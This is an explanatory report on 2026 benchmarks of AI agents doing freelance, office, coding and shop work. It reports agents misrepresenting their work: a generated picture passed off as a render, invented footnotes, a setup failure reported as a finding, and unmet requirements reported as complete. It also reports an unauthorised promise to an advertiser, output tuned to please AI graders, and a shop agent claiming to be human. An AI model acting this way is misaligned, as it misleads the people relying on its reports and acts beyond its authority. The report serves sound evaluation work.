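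Because agents tend to overrate their own work, the researchers also added a second agent as a critic. It opens the finished files, takes screenshots and compares them with the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises its work until the critic accepts it or the budget runs out. This addresses the main weakness of the agents tested at launch, which often submitted files with obvious faults. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved results and helped extra spending produce better work.

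These changes make it hard to say how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better models. The longer time limit and extra programs probably don't explain the rise on their own, since Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 already had both and scored only 3.75%. The critic may have contributed more. Running an older model such as Opus 4.6 with the July harness would help separate the effect of the harness from that of the model, but the Center for AI Safety hasn't published such a run.

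Fable 5 also had a larger budget, up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Safety gave it more because its tokens, the units of text that developers charge for, cost more, and a $50 limit would have cut off too many projects. This is a reasonable way to find out what Fable 5 can do, but it is less suitable for ranking the models, because an agent with a critic can use extra money for another round of corrections. If the other two models often reached their limits, some of Fable 5's lead may have come from its larger budget.

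An employer would also want to know the cost of each acceptable result. If every attempt had used its full budget, Fable 5 would have cost 240 × $150 / 38, or about $950 per accepted project. The same calculation gives $600 for Opus 4.8 and $800 for GPT-5.5. The freelancers charged $633 on average. Real agent costs were lower because many attempts finished within budget, but these figures leave out the time needed to find the 38 good deliverables among 240. The July scores are good evidence that Fable 5 could do more of the projects than earlier agents, but they don't show that it was better value than Opus 4.8.

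### Why AI graders couldn't replace people

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it. It built a grader from a leading model that opened both deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The researchers adjusted the grader's threshold until it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier agents, close to the 3.3% that people had accepted. Then they gave it work from two newer models:

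| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The grader accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables, 2.9 times the 15 that people accepted. For Opus 4.8, it accepted 2.3 times as many as people did. Other reasonable thresholds gave ratios of roughly 3 for GPT-5.5 and 2.5 for Opus 4.8. Even if the 43 GPT-5.5 deliverables included all 15 that people accepted, nearly two thirds of the work the grader approved would have been unacceptable to a client.

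It did rank the models in nearly the same order as the human results, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match). It could therefore help a developer see whether a new version is better than the last one, but it isn't reliable enough for an employer to use when deciding what to send to clients.

An apartment redesign shows what such a grader can miss. The client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted an accurate new plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of the bathroom. The pictures should have been renders, which a program calculates from a 3D model. GPT-5.5's 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures, and GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a render. An evaluator can discover this only by opening the 3D file and comparing its geometry with the picture.

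The Center for AI Safety argues that agents are bad at both completing and grading these projects because both tasks require skilled use of professional software. It also notes that OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

The AI critic may also help explain why the grader seemed accurate on earlier agents but not on the newest ones. If the July agents revised their work until an AI critic found no more faults, the remaining faults would tend to be ones that AI models miss, and a similar AI grader would miss them too. The researchers could check this by having the grader assess work that the same models produced without a critic.

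### Working time was a poor guide to difficulty

A common measure of an AI system's ability is its time horizon, the length of task it can complete reliably, measured in human working time. This measure relies on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety grouped the index's projects by the freelancers' reported hours and found that the agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer.

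Agents failed at some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a game by playing it in real time. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would have taken a person hours. Brand and Burnham looked at the public projects and found that multimedia work often takes people a long time because it has many fiddly details. A set of five earbud animations took 60 hours, and an arrangement of "Singin' in the Rain" took 30. Someone who moves objects by hand in an animation program spends hours on adjustments that an agent might make with a few lines of code.

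This makes length a less convincing explanation for low scores on other tests of professional work, but doesn't rule it out. The index mixes very different kinds of work, and a long animation could still be harder for an agent than a short one even if animation as a whole is easier than transcription. GPT-5.5 also passed only about 15 projects, and 16% of the projects have no recorded working time, so a moderate effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed. For now, a manager can't use the hours a project normally takes to predict whether an agent will complete it successfully.

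### How well the projects represent remote work

The index contains a lot of video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio and architecture. Mazeika and colleagues call it a highly representative sample of remote knowledge work. That seems too strong, because several of their rules pushed the sample towards design and media.

The index included only projects whose results evaluators could view in a web browser. This favoured pictures, sound and 3D models over work such as back-end programming, which builds the parts of a website that users don't see. The index also excluded most writing because AI systems could already do many of those projects, and this lowers the automation rate. The researchers did not remove individual projects just because a model had solved them, so the index is less biased towards AI's failures than a test that removes every question a model has solved.

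Other exclusions probably raise the score. The index leaves out customer service, tutoring, recruitment and project management, all of which depend on dealing with people. The Remote Labor Index paper acknowledges that an AI system could score 100% and still do worse than humans at such work.

These choices can have a large effect. Suppose that projects like those in the index make up 60% of a freelance market, and that an agent passes 41% of them. If the other 40% is routine writing and the agent passes 90% of it, its overall rate is 61%. If the other 40% requires working with clients and the agent passes 10% of it, its overall rate is 29%. An agent with the same index score could therefore succeed or fail at most of the market's work.

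The sample is more representative in length. The researchers looked at 275 completed Upwork jobs from 60 randomly chosen freelancers and found about the same average working time as in the index. They also compared the kinds of work, but for Upwork they counted categories, not jobs, so a category with ten jobs had the same weight as one with ten thousand. They note that counting jobs would give more weight to software work, which current agents do relatively well.

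Freelancers also chose which old projects to sell, for an average of $41. Brand and Burnham say the low pay may have given them little reason to make the tasks realistic. But they thought the ten public projects looked reasonable, and they consider the index more realistic than tests built from tasks that experts invent. They also think a tidy brief with all the files attached resembles freelance work more than office work, because an outsider starts with less background.

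Most remote workers are not outsiders of this kind. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores on the index to mean that people hand more of the execution to AI and spend more time planning and checking, while the jobs remain.

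## Epoch AI's test of AI on its own jobs

Unlike most freelancers, employees have to find much of what they need in shared folders, past work and their colleagues' habits. Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, has tested AI systems on this kind of work by giving them its own staff's tasks. In October 2026, the best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch concluded that they could not yet replace its workers.

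### Anson Ho's three tasks

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, had made a first attempt in February, which he describes in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). By then OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had matched professionals on GDPval, yet Ho saw little effect on the economy. He suspected that benchmarks tend to use tidy tasks because those are easy to score. So he gave up some rigour and tested AI on three messier tasks from Epoch's work, mostly his own. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each and counted a task as done only if he would want to use the result.

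The first task was to rebuild the web page for GATE, Epoch's economic model of AI automation. GATE has more than 40 parameters, which visitors can change to see how the forecasts respond. Ho gave Claude Code the academic paper, the existing page and descriptions of the graphs. Claude Code soon produced a working site, but its numbers were wrong. World economic growth started at 5% to 6% a year, fell to 3% as automation spread and then returned to where it had started, far below the official model's main forecast. Ho noticed the error because he knew the model, but a visitor might well have believed the graphs.

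For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write a newsletter article on how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. Ho supplied the data and a few sample articles, and told Claude not to look at any others because he had already published his own version. The first draft had no graphs, omitted some of the survey's questions and explained one forecasting error with unsupported claims. Ho then gave Claude about 40 comments over two rounds, much as colleagues do with his own drafts. Claude added graphs and links, but new errors appeared, and Ho decided he would rather start again than fix the draft.

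The third task was to publish a finished article on Epoch's website and on Substack, a newsletter platform. This takes Ho about two hours of dull copying and formatting. Claude, using a browser extension, couldn't copy the whole document at once. On a second try, it began reading the text one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, transferred the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled post to more than ten thousand subscribers.

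Ho then estimated when AI would succeed at each task:

| Task | Chance by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the GATE page | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish the article | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho finds writing an article much easier than building the web page, but he expects AI to take longer to get good at writing. There are more coding jobs than writing jobs, and they pay better, so AI companies have more reason to work on coding. Progress in writing is also harder to measure.

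His forecast for publishing depends on how quickly agents get better at using graphical interfaces, and they have improved a great deal since then. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy video game they play by clicking, to winning more than 90% of games at the base difficulty.

Even if AI can do all three tasks by early 2029, Ho doesn't expect to lose his job then. If AI gets better than Epoch's staff at preparing questions for a podcast, for instance, the hard part becomes asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He expects to spend more time on whatever AI still does badly, probably for several years.

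### The Epoch Automation Reports

In October, Epoch repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six leading models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model received its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new hire would. It had one attempt at each task and no help. Epoch scored the results against a rubric of the requirements it would apply to an employee's work.

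Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The best closed models did well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, but open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with that. All of these models had difficulty with open-ended work, such as designing an informative experiment and interpreting its results.

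Two of the five areas, short reports and interactive tools, resemble Ho's first two tasks. The low odds he gave AI for 2026 therefore look reasonable so far, although the October tasks were not the same as his.

### Why 65% is a failing score

On Epoch's scale, only a score of 100% means that Epoch can safely hand a task to AI. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these outputs if a person had submitted them. The leading models therefore finished none of the 11 tasks to the required standard.

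The average alone doesn't show this. Seven perfect outputs and four nearly worthless ones would also average about 65%, but Epoch could then have automated seven tasks.

A model can score fairly high on a rubric without producing any usable work. Suppose a rubric has 20 items and an output has the same independent chance *p* of meeting each one. The chance of meeting all of them is *p*²⁰, which is about 1 in 5,500 when *p* is 65%, 12% when *p* is 90%, and 54% when *p* is 97%. Real rubric items aren't independent, since an agent that misunderstands the task will fail several at once. Still, a model's score can rise for a long time before the model produces anything Epoch would accept, and acceptable work may then come quite suddenly.

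The items also differ in difficulty. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against taking 65% to mean that models are 65% of the way to automation.

They suggest that this threshold may explain why AI's economic effects have lagged behind its benchmark scores. If a person has to find and fix every mistake, a draft may save little time. Ho thought repairing his article would be more trouble than writing it himself, which supports this. But an employer doesn't have to hand over a whole task to benefit from AI. By February, Ho was using GPT-5.2 instead of Google for most of his searches, and a test of complete tasks would not count that.

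Epoch's standard is also strict in one respect, because people's work often needs revision too. Ho says he usually gets plenty of comments on his drafts. A new hire with one attempt and nobody to ask might also have failed some of these tasks.

### A faulty experiment and a cluttered chart

GPT-6 Astra made one of its mistakes in a pilot experiment, a small trial meant to reveal problems before researchers pay for the full study. The pilot evaluated other AI models, and Astra set their token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce, too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities.

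Suppose one of those models gets 70% of questions right when it can finish, and the limit cuts off 22% of its runs at random. Its measured score would be 0.78 × 70%, or about 55%. A model that reasons longer would reach the limit more often and its score would drop further, so the pilot could also rank the models in the wrong order. Rerunning the blank cases with a higher limit would show which failures were caused by the limit.

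A junior researcher could easily make the mistake of choosing the wrong limit. Basing a conclusion on it is more serious, because more than a fifth of the runs had come back blank, which should have prompted Astra to check the setup. Grading with a rubric could understate the damage, since a report might earn credit for running the experiment, presenting the results and stating a clear conclusion even though the conclusion is false.

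Another Epoch test from October also found AI weak at open-ended research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet? Not yet, but it will claim otherwise* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which agents try to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

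Fable 5.1 had a different problem when it was given many examples of Epoch's style and asked to design a chart. It included so much information that the chart didn't communicate anything well, while an Epoch designer with the same task drew a clean, simple one. Part of a designer's skill is deciding what to leave out, and finished examples don't show what was rejected. Hong and colleagues found that models were generally worse at picking up patterns from examples than at doing clearly defined tasks.

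AI does better with basic charts. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. This success rate may be good enough for charts because a person can spot a bad one at a glance and ask for another. Checking a pilot experiment takes much longer, so an employer would want AI to be right far more often before relying on it.

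Removing the task made little difference to the average. If it had stayed as a twelfth task with a full score, the leaders would have averaged 68%. But AI would have done one of 12 tasks to standard instead of none of 11. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, the remaining ones will always make AI look inadequate, even if it has taken over much of the office's work. Epoch can avoid this by continuing to report the tasks it removes.

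### The November results

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two newer models and four others on Epoch's tasks, and none met the standard for employees either. Yet Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points, higher than both GPT-6 Astra's 169 and the score predicted by the recent trend.

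A higher score on the index may not predict which of two models will do Epoch's work better. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, but the two were roughly tied on Epoch's tasks in October. Eleven tasks are too few to show that the models are equally good at this work, but any advantage Astra has was too small for the test to detect.

One possible reason is that solving hard problems and understanding what someone wants are different abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra is extremely good at the first and bad at the second. He adds that the model seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. This is only one writer's assessment, but if he is right, that is a good reason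 to have people who know the work do the grading.

Epoch's result is compatible with Mollick's verdict that Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, because his definition leaves out most actual jobs.

### What one employer's test can show

People who do a job know what a good result looks like and what it is for. An outside grader would have seen that Claude's GATE page worked, but might not have known that its growth figures were wrong. The models Epoch tested also had to find and use background information, which GDPval's self-contained briefs mostly don't require.

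However, the same familiarity can bias the grading. Ho compared Claude's article with his own and knew which was which. Employees may also prefer the house style to an equally good alternative, and they have a personal interest in whether a machine can do their job.

The sample is small, with about two tasks per area. If a system completes none of 11 tasks, its true success rate on similar tasks could be as high as 24% at the 95% confidence level. A score of zero would therefore be consistent with the Remote Labor Index, where GPT-6 Astra passed about a fifth of the projects when judged by clients' standards. With one attempt per task, the test also can't show how often a second attempt would succeed.

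If the 11 tasks are a fair sample, the results count against the claim that AI can do most of Epoch's work to Epoch's standard. They don't show how well AI would do at a law firm or a hospital. Ho thinks he uses AI more than 99% of people, but he says he can't tell workers in very different jobs how soon AI will be able to do their work.

### Repeating the test elsewhere

Ho suggests that people in other fields try a simple version of the test. They would choose three tasks they do regularly, preferably ones that take up much of their time, and spend a little while getting AI to attempt them. They would then record where it got stuck and forecast when it would overcome those obstacles. This takes an individual a few hours, but an employer would need stronger evidence before handing work over to AI.

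It would first need a detailed list of what its staff do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out that the US government's job database is too vague for this. One of its tasks for computer researchers is analysing problems to develop solutions that involve hardware and software, which could describe almost anything they do. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Ho instead divided AI research into more than 60 tasks, such as monitoring a training run and catching problems as they arise. They split a task further if AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. For each task, they rated how much current AI automates it:

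| Rating | What AI contributes |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Occasional convenience, such as looking something up |
| 2 | Real help with parts of the task, though a person does most of it |
| 3 | Large parts of the task, under close direction |
| 4 | Most of the task from a general request, with a person correcting and approving it |
| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement |

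The ratings are subjective, but they capture partial help that Epoch's 100% standard misses.

The employer could then draw a random sample from its list and look for recent examples of those tasks. Unpublished work is best because the model can't find the finished version online. Managers should write the rubric before they see any output and mark the items that would make the work unusable if wrong. Otherwise, points for a neat layout could partly make up for a false finding. The AI system needs the same files, accounts and examples as a new hire, but it should work on copies and have no way to publish or send anything. Some employees should do the same tasks under the same conditions, and the graders should not know who or what produced each result.

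The number of tasks the employer needs to test depends on the decision. To be 95% confident that a system succeeds at least nine times out of ten at one kind of task, the employer would have to see it succeed 29 times in a row. A much smaller test can still reveal serious problems, as Ho's did. The employer should also measure how long its staff spend checking and correcting the AI's work.

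## ORGWorld and the full workday without supervision

Epoch's staff chose each task and handed it over separately, but in most jobs an employee has to notice what needs doing, decide what comes first and get other people to do their share. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests whether an AI agent can do all of this correctly for a whole simulated day without supervision. The best of 18 models, Claude Fable 5.2, got 69.6% of the days entirely right. Gemini 4 Carbon got 55.4%, and 13 models scored below 20%.

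### One simulated day

ORGWorld, released on 2 December 2026, consists of 56 simulated companies, each with one nine-hour workday. The agent has nine business systems, 15 simulated colleagues and a company handbook, which has 29 documents according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). The agent must handle routine requests by following the handbook's procedures while moving a project forward across several departments. Only colleagues can complete the parts of that project, so the agent must find the right person, ask, wait and pass the result to whoever needs it next. New events during the day can change what is most urgent.

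In an invented example, the agent runs office operations for a company that is opening a new branch. Legal has to review the lease, finance has to issue a budget code, and IT can't order equipment until it has the code. While the agent waits for finance, an employee submits a travel claim. Under the company handbook, a manager must approve claims of that size, so the agent has to ask the manager before paying and remember to follow up. If it didn't contact finance until after lunch, IT may not finish by the end of the day. None of these steps is difficult, but the agent has to keep track of all of them for nine hours.

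This is one of the closest approximations so far to the multi-day assignment in Ng's test, but it has no human judge or training period.

### What counts as a solved day

Programs check the final state of the business, whether the agent met its deadlines, and whether it did anything prohibited. A day counts as solved only if the agent completed every required duty and took no prohibited action. Both conditions are necessary because an agent could avoid prohibited actions by doing nothing, or clear its inbox by approving every request without review.

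Fable 5.2 solved the equivalent of 39 of the 56 days (about 70%), and Gemini 4 Carbon solved the equivalent of 31 (about 55%). Three other models scored between 20% and 55%, and the remaining 13 scored about 20% or less. If each model tried each day once, the 95% confidence interval is 57% to 80% for Fable 5.2 and 42% to 68% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The test is therefore too small to establish which of the two is better, but both are clearly far ahead of most other models.

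An employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised would still find 69.6% low. If an agent had that chance of success each day and the days were independent, it would succeed on all five days of a workweek only about 16% of the time.

But the rule counts all failures equally. An unanswered request can usually wait until morning, whereas the company may never recover a payment to the wrong supplier. An agent that failed 17 days through small omissions would score 69.6%, the same as one that failed 17 days by breaking rules, though it would be much safer to employ.

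### How people score on simulated workdays

Wong combined expert review with checks that each day is solvable, but neither shows how often a competent employee would get everything right. Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026), in *CoworkerBench*, compared their benchmark of simulated workdays with nine related ones, including ORGWorld. They found that only theirs had people do the agent's job and reported those people's scores.

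CoworkerBench has 100 workdays in 60 occupations. The tasks are everyday ones, such as updating a schedule or sending an email, and most of the difficulty comes from the people involved. As in ORGWorld, the agent has to pass every check to pass the day. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, passing 68.2% of days on a single attempt, while professionals working alone passed 6.2%.

That result greatly understates what people can do. The participants were new to the company, and their clock ran eight times faster than real time, while each agent turn took 30 simulated seconds no matter how much the agent read. Barres and colleagues therefore call the human scores a floor.

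Even so, the result shows how harsh all-or-nothing scoring can be. The same people met 39.6% of the individual checks but got almost no credit for them. Someone with a year's experience at the company would do far better, but would probably also forget something on some days. As with Agents' Last Exam, without a human baseline we can't tell whether Fable 5.2's 69.6% falls short of human level.

Collecting a human baseline would not take very much time. Having one person work each of the 56 days would take 504 hours, less than a tenth of the time freelancers spent on the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Participants would also need some time beforehand to learn the handbook and the systems.

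### Promises an agent had no right to make

CoworkerBench also shows in detail how a workday goes wrong. In one task the agent is the programming director of a TV station, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. GPT-6.2 Astra rebuilt the schedule and told everyone who needed to know. But it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed, and the advertiser treated the slot as available. The agent made this mistake in two of its three attempts at the same day. In one of them it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the email had already gone out.

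Barres and colleagues sorted the checks by what makes them hard into technical ones, which the agent can pass alone with what it already has, and organizational ones, which depend on its relationship to other people. Averaged over the eleven models, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the organizational ones. They passed only 61.3% of the organizational checks that called for discretion or fairness, such as keeping a confidence. In one common failure, the agent refused to share a secret but revealed it in the refusal.

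Discretion was also the only area where the average agent had no clear lead over the professionals. It led them by 26 percentage points on technical checks and by 21 on the other organizational checks, but by only one point on discretion, well within the margin of error. The speeded-up clock is a less convincing explanation here, since keeping quiet takes no time.

Having agents reason more by raising their effort setting cut failures to take required actions by 30%, but cut forbidden actions by only 10%. If ORGWorld's agents behave similarly, extra reasoning will help them complete more duties without preventing many of the forbidden actions that spoil a day.

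The CoworkerBench scores are low partly by design because, like Humanity's First Exam, it includes only tasks that at least one model had failed.

### Most of the tests passed, few assignments finished

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) applies the idea of a simulated company to software development. The benchmark, released in November, has 101 assignments, each in a different real code repository, and a simulated engineering organization with 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a handoff note of just over 200 words, according to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026). On average, six colleagues hold the important requirements between them. The agent has to find out what they want, resolve contradictions, write and test the code, and report what it has done.

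Private tests then check the code. The key ones are fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and should pass once the new feature works. The two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, passed about 63% of these tests, but Astra completed only eight of the 101 assignments and Opus 5.5 only seven.

Opus 5.5 directed 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible, yet it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason is that when colleagues promised an answer later, the agents forgot to ask again about a third of the time, according to *В бенчмарке SWE-CoWork агенты не смогли выполнить и 8% реальных задач* (2026), a news item by a user of the Russian site Linux.org.ru. Agents also failed to implement some of the requirements they had obtained, and 31% of the requirements they reported as complete failed their tests. This is a serious problem for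 unsupervised work, because the manager has to rely on the agent's report.

Xuan also gave GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, all the requirements at the start, so they didn't have to ask anyone. Each model's pass rate on the key tests rose by about 16 percentage points, but they completed no more assignments than before.

This can happen for the same reason that a score on Epoch's rubrics can rise a long way before any work is acceptable. If an assignment had 20 independent requirements, raising the chance of meeting each from 63% to 79% would raise the completion rate from about one in 10,000 to one in 110. A test with 101 assignments could easily record zero completions at both rates. The real completion rate is higher than this calculation predicts because some assignments are much easier than others. Astra could probably finish the easy ones without the extra information.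 On the hard ones, a complete list removed one cause of failure, but coding errors, forgotten requirements and poor checking remained.

A gain of 16 points means that missing information had caused many of the failed tests, so the Linux.org.ru item goes too far in concluding that the agent understands the task and simply can't do it. With so few completed assignments, a small improvement in the completion rate could also have gone unnoticed.

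A similar gap appears when agents work without colleagues. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), coding agents build a program in steps, adding to their own earlier code. Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the steps but got every step right in only 18.5% of its attempts.

### Long computer workflows

Office workers also have to move information between programs that were never designed to work together. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 workflows of this kind, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It reads a tutorial, works out the correct amount from messy receipts, looks for supporting evidence in an email account and a bank's website, and finds the employee's details in an old report. Partway through, a new email changes the task. Two records disagree, and the agent can resolve this only by asking the user.

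The workflows average 27 checkpoints each, so the benchmark can measure both partial progress and full completion. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available credit but completed only 20.6% of the workflows. Agents completed almost none of the longest workflows, even though their partial scores stayed high.

XLANG Lab found that agents were good at clicking, typing and coding. They failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own mistakes.

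Scores have risen quickly since then. 中财网's *GPT-6Astra发布 AI加速替代数字劳动力* (2026), a Chinese financial news item from September, reports that GPT-6 Astra cut the time needed from 75 minutes to 40. It calls Astra's score of 72.6% a completion rate, but the score probably includes partial credit, so the comparable June figure is 54.8%, which makes the gain about 18 points in three months. Astra may complete well under 72.6% of workflows without a mistake, and an employer would need to know that share before letting it handle expense claims unsupervised.

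The same pattern of high partial scores and low completion appears in four of these tests:

| Test | Who did the work | Parts done | Whole jobs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-CoWork | GPT-6 Astra | About 63% of key tests | 7.9% |
| Multi-step SWE | Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% of steps | 18.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (June) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% of credit | 20.6% |
| CoworkerBench | Professionals working alone | 39.6% of checks | 6.2% |

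The last row shows that the gap is not unique to AI. In real offices, people close much of it by catching their mistakes, or having a colleague catch them, before the work goes out.

### One success and twenty in a row

Finishing a job once doesn't show that an agent would succeed again. Thinkingbox, the business workflow benchmark on which Kimi K3 succeeded unevenly, gives each model 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks. The tasks include refunds, hotel bookings, insurance claims and requests for IT access. A simulated customer or employee opens with a request and reveals further facts only if the agent asks.

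When the conversation ends, programs inspect the company's records. The score for an attempt is

*V* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₘ

where each *c* is 1 if the agent met that condition and 0 if it did not, so a single failure makes the whole score zero. In one type of task, an employee wants to enrol in the remaining onboarding courses. The agent must add the missing courses without duplicating any, and leave the request open until the employee has completed them. If it enrols the employee correctly but closes the request too early, it gets nothing.

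*One Success Isn't Reliability* reports these results for three models:

| Model | One attempt | At least one success in 20 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | not listed here | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 94% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

Opus 5 leads Kimi K3 by nine percentage points on a single attempt and by 30 on pass^20, the chance that all 20 attempts succeed. If Opus 5's attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded on all 20 attempts for only 0.03% of tasks. Instead, it always succeeds on nearly half the tasks and succeeds about 36% of the time on the rest. Kimi K3 always succeeds on less than a fifth of the tasks and succeeds about half the time on the rest.

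With a pattern like Opus 5's, an employer could try each kind of task 20 times and hand over only the kinds that never failed. This isn't completely safe, because it takes 29 successes in a row to be confident of a 90% success rate. The employer could hand over much less to Kimi K3.

Fable 5.2's result on ORGWorld could mean that the model always solves the same 39 days, or that it has a roughly 70% chance on every day. CoworkerBench suggests something in between. Fable 5.2 passed 36% of the days in that benchmark on all three attempts, 19% on none, and 45% on only one or two. For that 45%, a single successful trial would have given a manager false confidence in the model's reliability.

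### What simulated colleagues and scripted checks may miss

ORGWorld's designers wrote the lines its simulated colleagues speak, according to Barres et al., whose comparison also lists these colleagues as never at odds with the agent. This makes the test fair and repeatable, because every model meets the same people. But a real colleague may misread the question, object to the project or take offence at the tone of a message. The simulated user in Thinkingbox is also cooperative and never changes the goal, unlike many customers.

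CoworkerBench uses language models to play the colleagues, so they can improvise, press for an answer and refuse requests. Barres et al. acknowledge that these simulated colleagues may still be more patient or cooperative than people. When the researchers changed which model played the colleagues, the scores of three agents on 30 tasks didn't change significantly. That is reassuring about the choice of model, but the comparison included no human colleagues.

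Each simulated company also lasts only one day. An employee who sends a careless email on Monday may find on Thursday that nobody wants to help, and one who struggles with the handbook in the first week will know most of it by the third. A one-day test can't measure either effect, so its scores could be too high for an agent that annoys people or too low for one that learns quickly.

A grading program can check only for what its designers thought of. XLANG Lab gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the program checks only that the route passes through the right places, an agent could get credit for a driving route. A program can also wrongly reject a correct form because of a harmless difference in formatting. XLANG Lab searched for both kinds of error before releasing its tasks, and removed tasks it could not fix.

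Prohibited actions are especially hard to list in advance. A rule can forbid paying a claim without approval, but no list covers every tactless or misleading thing an agent might write to a customer. A solved day in ORGWorld is therefore free of the offences its designers anticipated, but it may include others.

An AI model's overall judgement is not a good substitute for the checks. Barres and colleagues had five models read 446 CoworkerBench runs without seeing the checks, and asked whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five each objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. They often described the act that broke the rule and approved of it. On the two days when GPT-6.2 Astra made the unauthorised offer to the advertiser, all five models approved every time they were asked. Fable 5.2 noticed that the sales manager had not yet replied, but reasoned that "the slot is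 hers to schedule", referring to the programming director.

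## Tests with a shop, a household robot and a robot arm

An agent that pays the wrong supplier in a simulated company loses points but no money. In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a real shop, which lost money. Other testers have since had language models control a household robot and a robot arm. The newest models control robots far better than those of a year ago, but in a simulated housework test in November 2026, no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

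### Claude as a shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, which evaluates the safety of AI systems. The two companies nicknamed the shopkeeper Claudius.

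In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes the instructions, under which Claudius owned a vending machine and had to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office's messaging service. People did the physical work. Andon Labs handled the logistics and, as Anthropic explains, also posed as a wholesaler. The shop therefore tested business judgement with real money and unscripted customers.

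Anthropic employees easily talked Claudius into selling products at a substantial loss, particularly tungsten cubes, which are small, very heavy metal novelties. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic’s vending machine became an AI café in just 12 months*, Claudius gave all its customers steep discounts and made up an address for payments through the app Venmo. At one point it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

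Claudius was bad at refusing people. Its losses probably had little to do with arithmetic, since it takes only subtraction to see that selling a cube for less than it cost loses money. The employees were more mischievous than most shoppers, which makes the test harsher than an ordinary shop would be, but any shop that gives discounts on request will soon attract people who ask for them. A human novice might also have lost money selling snacks from one fridge, but seems less likely to have sent customers to a payment account that didn't exist.

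### A second phase with an AI boss

Anthropic and Andon Labs then upgraded the model and made other changes. The Decoder reports that the second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and added shops in New York and London. The business became profitable, and weeks with negative margins largely stopped.

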